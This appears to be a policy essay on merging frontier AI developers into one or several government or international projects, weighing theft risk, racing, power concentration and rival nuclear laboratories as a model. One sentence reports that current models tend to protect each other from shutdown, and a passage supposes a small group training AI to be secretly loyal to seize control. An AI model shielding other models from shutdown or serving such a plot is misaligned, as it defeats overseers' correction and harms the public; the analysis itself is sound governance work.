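Authorities will find it hardest to protect lineages if investment in AI collapses. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, has warned about mergers after an AI bust. US and EU authorities may approve the sale of a failing company to a rival if the company would otherwise leave the market and no other buyer would harm competition less. In a bust, several developers could make that argument within months of each other, and the only buyers with enough cash might be the cloud and chip companies that already have stakes in them. The Pentagon approved many defence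 mergers under similar pressure in the 1990s.

Authorities could prepare for a developer's failure by requiring developers to keep their training data, code and saved models in a form that another company could take over. They could also require a failing developer to look for a buyer without a frontier model before selling to one that has one. If no such buyer exists, they could require the purchaser to keep training the acquired model family for a few years. They should expect some evasion, because a purchaser can officially continue a model family while giving it too little computing power to compete.

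## Proposals to merge frontier AI into one or a few secured projects

Some people who worry about powerful AI want governments to merge its developers into one or a very few tightly guarded projects, whereas competition authorities try to keep rival developers separate. Most of the merger proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the research group Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do, more cheaply than they can.

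*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, points out that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. "Manhattan Project" has the same problem. Some of these proposals would close every rival project in participating countries. Others would add one more developer or only change who owns shares in the existing ones.

### Who would own, build and guard it

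Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a US government project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to take charge of AGI development by about 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies joining more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would work in secure facilities under the national security chain of command, and Congress, the courts and elections would check the project as they check the military. He justified this mainly by rivalry with China, writing that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*). His plan would end separate frontier development in the United States but not in China.

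The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar-sounding proposal in November 2024, calling for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The Commission asked Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, but did not propose merging any of them. Several companies could win such contracts, so the programme would resemble the Pentagon's recent AI purchases more than the wartime bomb project.

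A "CERN for AI" would be a joint laboratory that its member states fund and run, like the European particle physics centre it is named after. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that its membership could be limited to Western allies or include the whole world. He sees security as its biggest difficulty, because its staff would come from many countries, some might have diplomatic protection, and any of them could be a spy. Physicists at CERN have no comparable secrets to protect. Companies and governments could also continue their own projects unless a treaty stopped them, so the laboratory would only add one more.

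The most detailed design is "Intelsat for AGI", from Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. Intelsat was the treaty organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, and its members' votes depended largely on how much they invested. The AGI version would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries could join later and buy shares.

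The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to publish its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block one. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founding government would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold a part of the encrypted weights, so that no country could take the model for itself.

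Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval. That limit is a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Countries outside the project that ignored the limit would lose all AI-related trade with its members. The design would therefore end independent frontier projects in a large part of the world, at least until a permanent arrangement replaced it. Forethought does not plan to pursue the idea further. The design's author has become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

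In 2026 the debate turned to public ownership. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the government to take over the two companies if they fail financially. Public laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models, and regulated utilities, like those for water or electricity, would run the data centres. Schneier and Sanders are mostly concerned with accountability and waste, and don't discuss how to protect the weights. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies without paying for them. Bostrom describes the Act as letting the government demand information and have its own orders filled first, which is far short of taking ownership. The US Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private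 property.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to give the public a 50% stake in each large AI company through a wealth fund. OpenAI's Sam Altman told him that he supported the principle but not the 50% (Euronews, 2026). David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the bill, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea of government stakes (Ma, 2026). Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, told other technology executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" (Fortune, 2026). A public shareholding would leave the companies separate, so it would not by itself reduce the number of lineages.

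| Proposal | Owner | Builder | Security | Main check | Rival projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Government and companies, in a form he leaves open | Combined US teams | Government facilities | Congress, courts, elections | End in the US |
| US-China Commission | Companies | Contractors | Left open | Congress, through funding | Continue |
| CERN for AI | Member states | International staff | Difficult with staff from many countries | Member states | Continue unless a treaty bans them |
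| Intelsat for AGI | Member states and investors | One or more contractors | Divided weights, shutdown switches | Two-thirds votes | End in member countries |
| Schneier and Sanders | US government | Public laboratories | Not covered | Congress | Other companies continue |
| Senator Sanders | Half public, half private | Existing companies | Companies' own | Public shareholding | Continue |

### The case for merging

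When several companies have frontier models, a thief needs only one of them to have made a mistake. A single project would have one set of weights to guard, and a government could afford to guard it very well.

A single project could also pause if a problem appears. Bostrom describes a leading developer that wants to pause at a critical level of capability to give its safety team time to add safeguards. If a less careful rival is close behind, pausing mostly lets the rival take the lead. Forethought thinks the ability to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable, and that a temporary monopoly could also develop the less dangerous uses of AI first. Companies could agree to slow down, but the agreement could violate antitrust law and wouldn't bind companies outside it.

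Merging would also bring safety researchers together. If four companies each have 100 people looking for dangerous behaviour, a merged project could put all 400 to work on one model. Inspectors would need to learn only one set of systems and persuade only one management team. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, concedes that high safety standards may be harder to coordinate when development is spread out.

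These are good reasons, especially for anyone who thinks a single misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. But they all assume that the people running the project would use their freedom from competition to be careful.

### Racing, security and power

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote the most thorough analysis of this question, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They examine what would change if the US government either merged all American AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one.

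A merger would end the race between American companies, but Hadshar and Davidson expect the benefit to be smaller than it seems, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition can also make AI safer. Companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Some may also win customers with a safer product, if customers can tell that it is safer.

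Merging American projects could ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling computing power might reduce racing by lengthening the American lead, since a country with a long lead has time to stop and test its models. But China might respond by merging its own projects. Bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas might slow the American project, and China might try to slow it further, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it harder to pause when a pause mattered most.

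On security, Hadshar and Davidson agree that one project would have fewer systems to attack and more money to defend them. It would also be a more attractive target, and China might try to steal its weights earlier, before the defences were ready. The merged project could also employ more people. One of them gives the example of three laboratories with 100 employees each merging into a project that grows to 1,000 with government money, which would give spies more people to recruit. They conclude that merging would make theft harder but would also lead thieves to put more effort into it, and that nobody knows which effect is larger.

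Some opponents of merging frontier AI into a single project object mainly because it would concentrate power. Without rival companies, fewer outside experts would be able to recognise misconduct, and fewer would have a motive to expose it. No competitor would force the project to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. The project would also be closer to the president than any one of several companies could be. In the worst case, a small group could train the AI to be secretly loyal to them and use it to take permanent control of the country.

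The project's founders could try to prevent this by forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media, and by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold once the project was extremely powerful. A monopoly doesn't need to offer good products to survive, as a company with competitors does, so it offers them only as long as somebody enforces the rules.

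They tentatively conclude that merging would probably do more harm than good, but stress that they could easily be wrong. They would change their minds if governments could secure one project but not several, or could not regulate separate companies. They would also reconsider if China would not speed up much in response, or if the danger from misaligned AI outweighed the danger of dictatorship. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. They also think that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

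The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is some evidence for their worry about power. When the government punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, the company could go to court and keep selling to other customers. The head of a single government project could resign in protest but would have little else to bargain with.

### More draws from the urn

Readers of a forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project* raised several objections. One commenter compares each AGI project to a draw from an urn of aligned and misaligned AI systems, so more projects mean more draws. The commenter believes that attackers generally have an advantage over defenders, so drawing an aligned system a few months earlier would give little protection against a misaligned one. The commenter concludes that the world should run as few projects as possible and inspect each system carefully.

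One author replied that a single responsible developer could also rescue everybody else. It might find and share a reliable way to align AI, produce convincing evidence that standard training creates dangerous systems, or show that safe development can be profitable. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable methods to their competitors, and had seen no "race to the top" on safety so far. The author accepted that the argument might reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. In a later comment, the author was more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

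Nobody has shown whether one bad future AI system would be enough to cause a catastrophe, as the commenter's argument requires, or whether good systems could contain it, as the author's requires. Current models tend to protect each other from shutdown, which is a discouraging sign for containment.

Another commenter complained that the analysis missed the most important effect of merging, a large slowdown in AI progress. People who want more time for safety research would count this in favour of a merger. The commenter gave the example of nuclear fusion, where researchers in the 1960s were trying many kinds of reactor until supporters of one design, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century. The commenter suspects that better designs remained undiscovered as a result. Others replied that progress in fusion depended on better magnets, materials and electronics,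 so central funding may not have caused the delay. That dispute is hard to settle, but the example shows how one funder's early choice can remove technical variety from a whole field.

A third commenter pointed out that an AI project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and code. A single project would probably be run less well than the best of several competing companies, and outsiders would have nothing to compare it with. South Korea's elimination of Motif suggests that officials may also have trouble picking the right team.

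### What merging does to the odds

Suppose that each project has a 20% chance of losing its weights to a thief over some period, independently of the others. With n projects, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

This gives 20% for one project and 59% for four. The table shows these figures next to the risk of a dangerous flaw, using the earlier assumptions of a 10% risk per model and a shared-cause fraction of one fifth.

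| Projects | At least one theft | Every model has a dangerous flaw | At least one model has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 4 | 59% | 2.0% | 30% |

If one flawed model is enough to cause a disaster, a single project is best on every count. If the world mainly needs at least one sound model, adding a second project helps far more than adding a third and fourth. Going from one project to two raises the chance of theft by 16 percentage points and lowers the chance that every model is flawed by 7.3 points, which is worthwhile if having only flawed models would be more than about twice as bad as a theft. Going from two to four raises the chance of theft by another 23 points and lowers the chance that every model is flawed by only about 0.65 points, so having only flawed models would have to be about 35 times as bad as a theft. The inputs are invented,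 but the result happens to match the view of the author who preferred two projects to both one and six.

However, the 59% depends on how thieves behave. It assumes that each of the four projects attracts as many attacks as a lone project would. Suppose that attacks arrive at random. Let a be the number of attacks on the merged project, as a multiple of the number on one separate project, and let s be the chance that an attack succeeds, as a multiple of the present chance. The chance of a theft from the merged project is then

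1 − 0.8^(a × s)

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Same number of attacks | 4 times as many | 8 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 20% | 59% | 83% |
| Half | 11% | 36% | 59% |
| A quarter | 5% | 20% | 36% |

If all the thieves who used to attack four companies turn to the merged project, it faces four times as many attacks as each company did. Without better security, the chance of a theft stays at 59%. If the project also attracts new thieves and faces eight times as many attacks, it has to halve the thieves' success rate to keep the chance of a theft at 59%.

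People disagree about whether a merger would attract more attempts at theft. A commenter argued that a model of a given capability is equally worth stealing whoever built it, so it is fairer to compare projects at the same level of capability. The authors replied that if the US government put all its resources into one project, China would take this as a sign that AGI mattered enormously and try much harder to get it. Their reply is convincing for a project like Aschenbrenner's, which aims to beat China. It applies less to an international project that China could join, as Forethought's draft treaty allows.

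Separate projects can also be more secure than a single one. Four projects with a 5% risk of theft each, as in the earlier European example, would have a slightly lower combined risk than one project with a 20% risk. One author expects the US government could bring two to five projects to the fourth of RAND's security levels, and maybe the fifth.

Several commenters replied that thieves will go for the weakest project. They have a point. If three projects each have a 10% risk of theft and the fourth has a 50% risk, the average is still 20%, but the chance of at least one theft is 64%. Bringing the weakest project up to the others' standard would cut that chance to 34%. A government worried mainly about theft could therefore get much of the benefit by setting a strict minimum standard, and closing any project that can't meet it, before it considers merging the rest.

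### Shares instead of nationalisation

Bostrom's alternative, "open global investment", would keep AGI development in companies whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy. In one version, a single American firm called AGI Corp would sell ordinary shares to anyone, but might reserve shares with ten or a thousand times as many votes for founders and citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. A cap might limit any one country's holdings to 20%. The US government would still regulate the company and could stop it from developing or releasing a dangerous model.

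The government would also promise not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it. To make these promises believable, AGI Corp could put data centres and copies of its weights in several countries. It could also design the data centres to stop unless enough foreign governments regularly sent an encrypted signal of approval. Bostrom hopes that rival countries would be less desperate to build their own AGI if they shared in the profits and had some say in decisions. Influential shareholders would also have a personal reason to resist a seizure.

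He argues that this would also be fairer than a national project, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same and 1 when one person has everything. If Americans owned a nationalised project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the global figure would be 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. This is a reasonable reply to people who assume that public ownership is always more equal, but the improvement is small. People with no savings would own nothing under either arrangement, unless a government or charity bought shares for them.

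The plan needs no new institutions and little public money, so a government could adopt it quickly. But its protections against seizure have drawbacks. Every foreign data centre that holds a copy of the weights is another place they could be stolen from, and the signal system would let foreign governments switch off the model. In an emergency, the US government might also regret having promised to leave the company alone.

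Ownership is also separate from the number of lineages. AGI Corp could have a hundred million shareholders and only one base model. Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one such company or several. With one company, the government could deny advanced chips to AGI Corp's competitors and waive antitrust law so that it could buy those competitors. With several, the arrangement would be close to the present one, except that more people would own shares and have stronger guarantees that they could keep them.

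### Critics of the bomb analogy and of state control

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, oppose a secret military project but want a very large public one. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They prefer the Apollo programme as a model because it was civilian and open and helped create new industries. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, a share that would now be about $100 billion.

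They give several reasons not to develop AI the way the atomic bomb was developed. By their count, nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet it lost the public's trust, partly because people associated it with weapons. Secret AI development could cause the same suspicion. A contest to build enormous data centres and power stations would also favour China, which they say is adding electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. Above all, they expect AGI to be useful in almost every field, so the country that applies it most widely would win, and a model that few people could use would help little.

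Most of these are objections to secrecy rather than to merging, and a merged project could be civilian and fairly open. Chessen and Martell also call expensive models national assets that need protection from theft, which limits how open any such project could be. Their warning against relying on one technical method is more convincing. Their programme would fund alternatives to the transformer, in case China finds a better approach first.

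Gibbons finds one helpful parallel with nuclear weapons. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which worries many people, and the heads of AI companies now make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions. Merging the companies would not solve this problem, because it would replace several chief executives with one director or with the president. Congress would at least know whom to question, but a bad decision would no longer be limited to one of several companies.

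R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the free-market case against all of these plans. It treats public shareholdings as a soft form of nationalisation and rejects them along with outright ownership. It mainly argues that markets discover what works by letting many firms try different things, whereas officials who own AI companies would have to decide which firms and technical solutions deserve support. It says general taxes and regulations could deal with the risks instead.

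Nobody knows which method will turn out to be safe, which is a strong argument against putting all the money into one. But markets have produced less variety than the case for competition implies, given how similar current frontier models are in their errors and design. Markets alone will also not provide enough security, because competition does not make a company pay for most of the harm others would suffer if its model were stolen.

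### Which plans leave room for a second lineage

Suppose that four American lineages and one Chinese lineage each have a fifth of the world's usage, so the effective number of lineages is 5. If the American companies merge, keep only one base model and retain all their customers, the shares become 80% and 20%, and the effective number falls to about 1.5. If a CERN for AI instead adds a sixth lineage and wins an equal share, the number rises to 6.

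Aschenbrenner's project would leave a single lineage of frontier models unless its managers chose to train several base models. So would the one-company version of Bostrom's plan. The US-China Commission's contracts, Senator Sanders's shareholdings and the multi-company version of Bostrom's plan would allow the existing lineages to continue but would not guarantee it. Schneier and Sanders would turn two companies into public bodies, but they also want to end "perpetually dueling training runs", so their plan might end one of the two companies' lineages.

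Some ideas for limiting a merged project's power would add suppliers without adding model lineages. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project could do only the initial large-scale training and the safety tests, while many private companies adapt the resulting models and sell them. Customers would have a choice of products and prices, and the central project would have less influence over how people use AI, but every product would have the same base model. To stop any one developer from getting too far ahead, they also suggest making the leader sell the weights of its older models to rivals. This would help the rivals keep up, but would also tempt them to build on the leader's weights rather than their own.

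Only two of the plans are designed to produce variety. Chessen and Martell would fund different technical approaches. In the forum discussion, a commenter recommended a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's founder, for a coalition that would coordinate the development of several AGIs, using a separate computing cluster for each training run. The members could agree on safety rules and still have other models to use if one went wrong.

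The draft treaty in Intelsat for AGI lets the project hire "one or more companies". A small change in this direction would be to require at least two, each starting from its own random weights. The members would have to pay for another training run and guard another set of weights. With the assumed figures, this would raise the risk of theft from 20% to 36% but cut the risk of having only flawed models from 10% to 2.7%, provided that the two companies stayed as independent inside the project as they would have been outside it.

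## Competing teams inside one project: the two US nuclear weapons laboratories

A merged AI project could employ two rival developers, but both would answer to the same authority. The United States has run its nuclear weapons programme this way since 1952. Two laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, design the nuclear parts of its weapons for one government agency. They competed for four decades and have since mostly checked each other's work.

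### Parallel routes to the first bombs

The Manhattan Project, often invoked by people who want a single AI project, avoided relying on a single method. Its scientists could make a bomb from uranium-235, which is 0.72% of natural uranium and very hard to separate from the rest, or from plutonium, which forms in a nuclear reactor. By 1941 they had identified seven ways to separate the uranium-235 (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

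In May 1942 a review found no front runner among three of these methods and the plutonium route, and recommended developing all four as fast as possible, according to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*. Gosling, who wrote the department's official history, adds that money was readily available and that the outcome of the war might have been at stake.

Managers narrowed the options as they learned more. Leslie Groves, the general who took over in September, soon dropped the centrifuge method. That autumn a committee of scientists considered spending everything on the electromagnetic method, which Ernest Lawrence's team at Berkeley had pushed into the lead, but one member talked the others out of it (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). In December President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for two uranium methods and for plutonium. Los Alamos also developed two bomb designs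 side by side, and its scientists doubted the plutonium design enough to insist on a full test.

Lenfle stresses that the project eventually combined three separation methods instead of picking one, with some plants feeding partly enriched uranium to others. RAND economists later studied parallel development and concluded that the benefit of extra attempts falls rapidly beyond three or four. They recommended parallel development when nobody can choose a method with confidence and there is too little time to try them one after another. Both conditions plausibly apply to making very capable AI safe.

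### Why Livermore was founded

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller lobbied for a second weapons laboratory because he thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, resisted until the Air Force supported the idea and Ernest Lawrence offered a site at Livermore, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998). The new laboratory opened in September 1952 with a first-year budget of $600,000.

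The government also wanted to reduce the risk that one group of designers would share a blind spot. It therefore told Livermore to work on different designs from those of Los Alamos, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis, adds that Congress supported the competition and that an informal rule discouraged the laboratories from duplicating each other's work.

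Livermore's early tests went badly. The first, in March 1953, failed, leaving more than half of the steel tower under the bomb standing. The second failed 11 days later, and the laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, yielded 100 kilotons instead of the expected megaton, according to its own anniversary history. Los Alamos scientists were gleeful about the first two failures, according to Bartman's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2023).

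Livermore's designs began to work in 1955. A year later Teller told the Navy that within five years Livermore could build a one-megaton warhead small enough for a submarine's missile. By his account, everyone else at the meeting, including the Los Alamos representatives, said that nobody could do it in the near future. The Navy deployed the warhead in 1960. If the government had closed Livermore after three failures, it would probably have waited longer for this weapon.

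The laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. The National Academies credit the competitions with smaller warheads and better safety systems, though nobody can know what one laboratory with the whole budget would have achieved. Los Alamos also showed that Livermore's idea for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion was infeasible.

The comparison with AI has an important weakness. The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and a failed test was hard to explain away. No test of an AI model can show as clearly whether the model has a hidden dangerous flaw.

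### Checking weapons without exploding them

The laboratories lost their own definitive test when the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. They now depend on computer simulations and deliberately use different programs and different models of how plutonium behaves. Bartman reports that the laboratories share time on Livermore's Sierra supercomputer but keep their weapons codes separate. The two teams have more reason to trust their results if they are similar, and they look for the cause of any differences.

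Since 2008 the laboratories have had a formal process for this. The director of each laboratory asks a team at the other one to assess the weapons he is responsible for. The team uses its own tools and reports directly to him, and he considers its findings and his own designers' response before writing his annual letter on the state of the weapons. The process doesn't pick a winner or affect funding, which former directors consider important to its success. A 2003 law also requires "red teams", with members from both laboratories and from Sandia, which makes the non-nuclear parts, to challenge the designers' assumptions.

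The National Academies found these reviews healthy. Comparing the laboratories' approaches to plutonium, for instance, resolved some long-standing disagreements. The committee looked for cases where a review had missed a problem and found no clear example. This is only mildly reassuring, because without nuclear tests a missed problem could stay hidden for years. The committee also thought that designers often catch their own mistakes while preparing for a review. That benefit may not require a fully independent rival.

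Design competition has fared much worse. By 2015 the laboratories had not held a full contest for a new nuclear design since 1992, and the committee expected the last staff with practical experience of designing or testing weapons to be gone within about a decade. Staff had worked on paper studies, but these did not show whether anyone could build the designs.

One such study, for a "Reliable Replacement Warhead", produced innovative designs but also a lot of bad feeling. Each team had to criticise the other's work at a large early meeting in front of government officials, before the engineers had discussed the problems among themselves. Congress cancelled the programme before anyone had built a prototype. The committee recommended writing the selection criteria in advance, holding a technical review before any public presentation, and running a prototype competition perhaps every five years.

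It also heard a warning that the two laboratories were becoming less independent, because staff move between them and the government encourages them to share codes and methods. This cooperation saves money every year, but its drawback appears only if both laboratories make the same mistake.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Separate teams can make the same mistakes even if they never communicate. Knight and Leveson tested this on software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers had proposed "N-version programming", in which several teams write a program for the same task and a computer takes a majority vote on the answers. The method should be extremely reliable if the programs fail independently.

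Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

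Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which fails when the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The same faults appeared at both universities, and the programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of them.

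Voting still reduced failures by more than 90%. The average program failed in 0.07% of cases, and a vote among three programs failed in 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in about 0.0001%.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students objected that the programmers had worked casually and tested too little. They said their own, stricter experiments had found few identical faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that the experiment's programs were more reliable than the critics' own, where the critics had reported failure rates. The critics had also counted faults instead of testing statistically whether the programs failed together, which can happen even when their faults differ. A NASA group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and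 also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

The reply is convincing on the main point. The critics had a better argument about what counts as failure, since Knight and Leveson treated a vote as failed even if the programs gave different wrong answers. In some systems, disagreement is a useful warning. Swedish railways used two signalling programs and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. But an aircraft that needs an answer immediately may not be able to stop safely.

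### Why hard cases cause shared errors

Some parts of a task are harder for everyone. Suppose that 1% of cases are hard, that each team has a 10% chance of failing on a hard case, and that nobody fails on the others. Each team then fails on 0.1% of all cases. If failures were spread evenly, two teams would both fail on one case in a million. But their failures all fall among the hard cases, so the chance is

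0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in ten thousand, a hundred times as high. More generally, if θ is the chance of failure on a particular case, two teams both fail with probability

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how unevenly the difficulty is spread. Keeping the teams in separate buildings does nothing to reduce it.

However, teams that use different methods may find different cases hard. If the two teams' hard cases did not overlap in this example, they would never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. This is a good reason to give rival teams different instructions, as the government did with Livermore, instead of separating them and hoping they think differently.

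Cost used to be the main objection to writing several versions of a program, but language models have made writing them cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the method again. If one model writes all the versions, however, they may be more alike than the 27 students' programs were.

### What a merged AI project should keep apart

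A merged AI project would have to decide separately about each part of its work. The table gives one possible division.

| | Keep separate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Selection and filtering, plus some sources for each team | Storage and legal clearance |
| Base models | Starting weights and all large training runs | Chips and electricity |
| Training methods | Post-training, teacher models and graders | Reports of flaws and incidents |
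| Staff | Researchers and technical leaders | Guards and administrators without access to the weights |
| Evaluators | Two groups with their own hidden tests | A common set of tests for comparison |

The two teams should at least train separate base models, because post-training may not fix a flaw in the original weights. Neither team should train on the other's outputs or use the other's model as a grader. The project should also ask the teams to use different methods. For example, one team could train a general assistant in the usual way while the other builds something like LawZero's Predictor.

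The project could tell both teams about a flaw immediately but let each try its own fix, and require both to use the same fix only if that fix turned out to be much safer.

The teams also need rules on staff transfers. Researchers who move take useful habits with them, so the project could limit moves between the technical teams and make transferred researchers wait before they review former colleagues' work.

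### Protecting the weaker team

Managers will be tempted to move chips from the weaker team to the stronger one, especially if a foreign rival is catching up. Livermore's early failures suggest that the project should guarantee each team enough money for at least two full training runs. If a team does badly, the project can replace its leaders before considering closing it. Reviewers should also give a team credit for finding flaws that the other team missed, even if its model scores worse.

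Sandia once moved work from its main site to its smaller Livermore branch because the branch had too little work to keep its designers skilled. The two sites' work later became a single programme. Protection that depends on managers' goodwill may not last, so it would be safer to put the minimum budget in the law or treaty that creates the project.

Outside customers can also help. The Navy gave Livermore its first big success, and the Army later became one of its most reliable clients. Some people in the debate about merging have suggested that one AI project could train models for several parties. If two governments each paid for their own training run, instead of adapting a shared base model, the project's director could not easily cancel either run.

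The project also has to decide who sees both teams' results. Engineers probably speak most openly if criticism goes first to the other team and the director, as in the nuclear reviews. But a director under pressure to release a model might ignore a bad report. A sensible compromise would give the engineers a few weeks to correct mistakes and then send both reports, with any remaining disagreement, to an outside inspector. The inspector should hear about any immediate danger at once. The two groups of evaluators should record their conclusions before they see each other's, or the second group may simply agree with the first.

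### The cost of dividing the computing budget

Splitting a computing budget delays both teams. Suppose that capability depends only on effective computing, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the training methods. If an undivided project's effective computing grows by a factor of g each year, a team with a share f of the budget lags behind it by

12 × ln(1/f) / ln(g) months

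Nobody knows what g would be for a merged project, so the table uses two assumptions. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the larger team.

| Split | Delay if computing grows 4 times a year | Delay if it grows 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 6 months for both | 3.6 months for both |
| 90/10 | 0.9 and 20 months | 0.5 and 12 months |

The project could also spend more to avoid delaying its main team. On a budget of $10 billion, a second team of equal size would cost another $10 billion, while one that received a tenth of the enlarged total would cost about $1.1 billion. These figures leave out staff, experiments that both teams would repeat, and any time the teams save by learning from each other.

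Splitting computing equally between two teams looks like less of a sacrifice when compared with what each company had before a merger. If four equal companies merged, each of two equal teams would have twice the computing of any former company. In a 90/10 split, the smaller team would have only 40% of what one company had.

The best split depends on what the second team is for. A model 12 to 20 months behind would be a poor replacement for the leading one, but it might be a useful checker, since frontier models and much weaker ones made nearly separate errors in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. A project that wants a fallback would need a split much closer to equal. The second team could start small, as Livermore did, and get a larger share once its approach showed promise.

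### One master for both teams

The main objection is that rival teams inside a project still share its management, security and political leadership. The University of California managed both weapons laboratories for the Atomic Energy Commission from the start. In 1992 a single national decision stopped nuclear testing at both, and Congress ended both teams' designs when it cancelled the replacement warhead. These may have been good decisions, but having a second laboratory would not have prevented bad ones from affecting both.

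The earlier estimate for two AI developers assumed that a fifth of each one's 10% risk of a dangerous flaw came from common causes. Merging the developers into one project could raise that fraction, because problems such as a rushed deadline or a mistaken safety requirement would affect both teams.

| Share of the risk that is common to both teams | Chance that both models are flawed |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 2.7% |
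| One half | 5.3% |
| Four fifths | 8.0% |

With only one team, the chance would be 10%, so even the middle case removes almost half the risk. In the last case, a second team would be hard to justify at half the budget.

Internal competition protects less against theft and the abuse of power. One corrupt administrator might expose both sets of weights if the teams used the same keys. A president who wanted a secretly loyal AI could give both teams the same order. The second team might make the plot harder to hide, because more experts would have to stay silent, but they would all work for the same employer.

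Reviewers from outside the project can partly make up for this. According to the National Academies, Sandia's own reviews once missed a mathematical error in a safety signal for a weapon's firing system, and a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found it. An AI project could similarly give an allied government's experts access to both teams' models and let them publish a warning if the director ignored their findings. Giving these experts access would increase the risk of leaks, but their jobs would not depend on the project.
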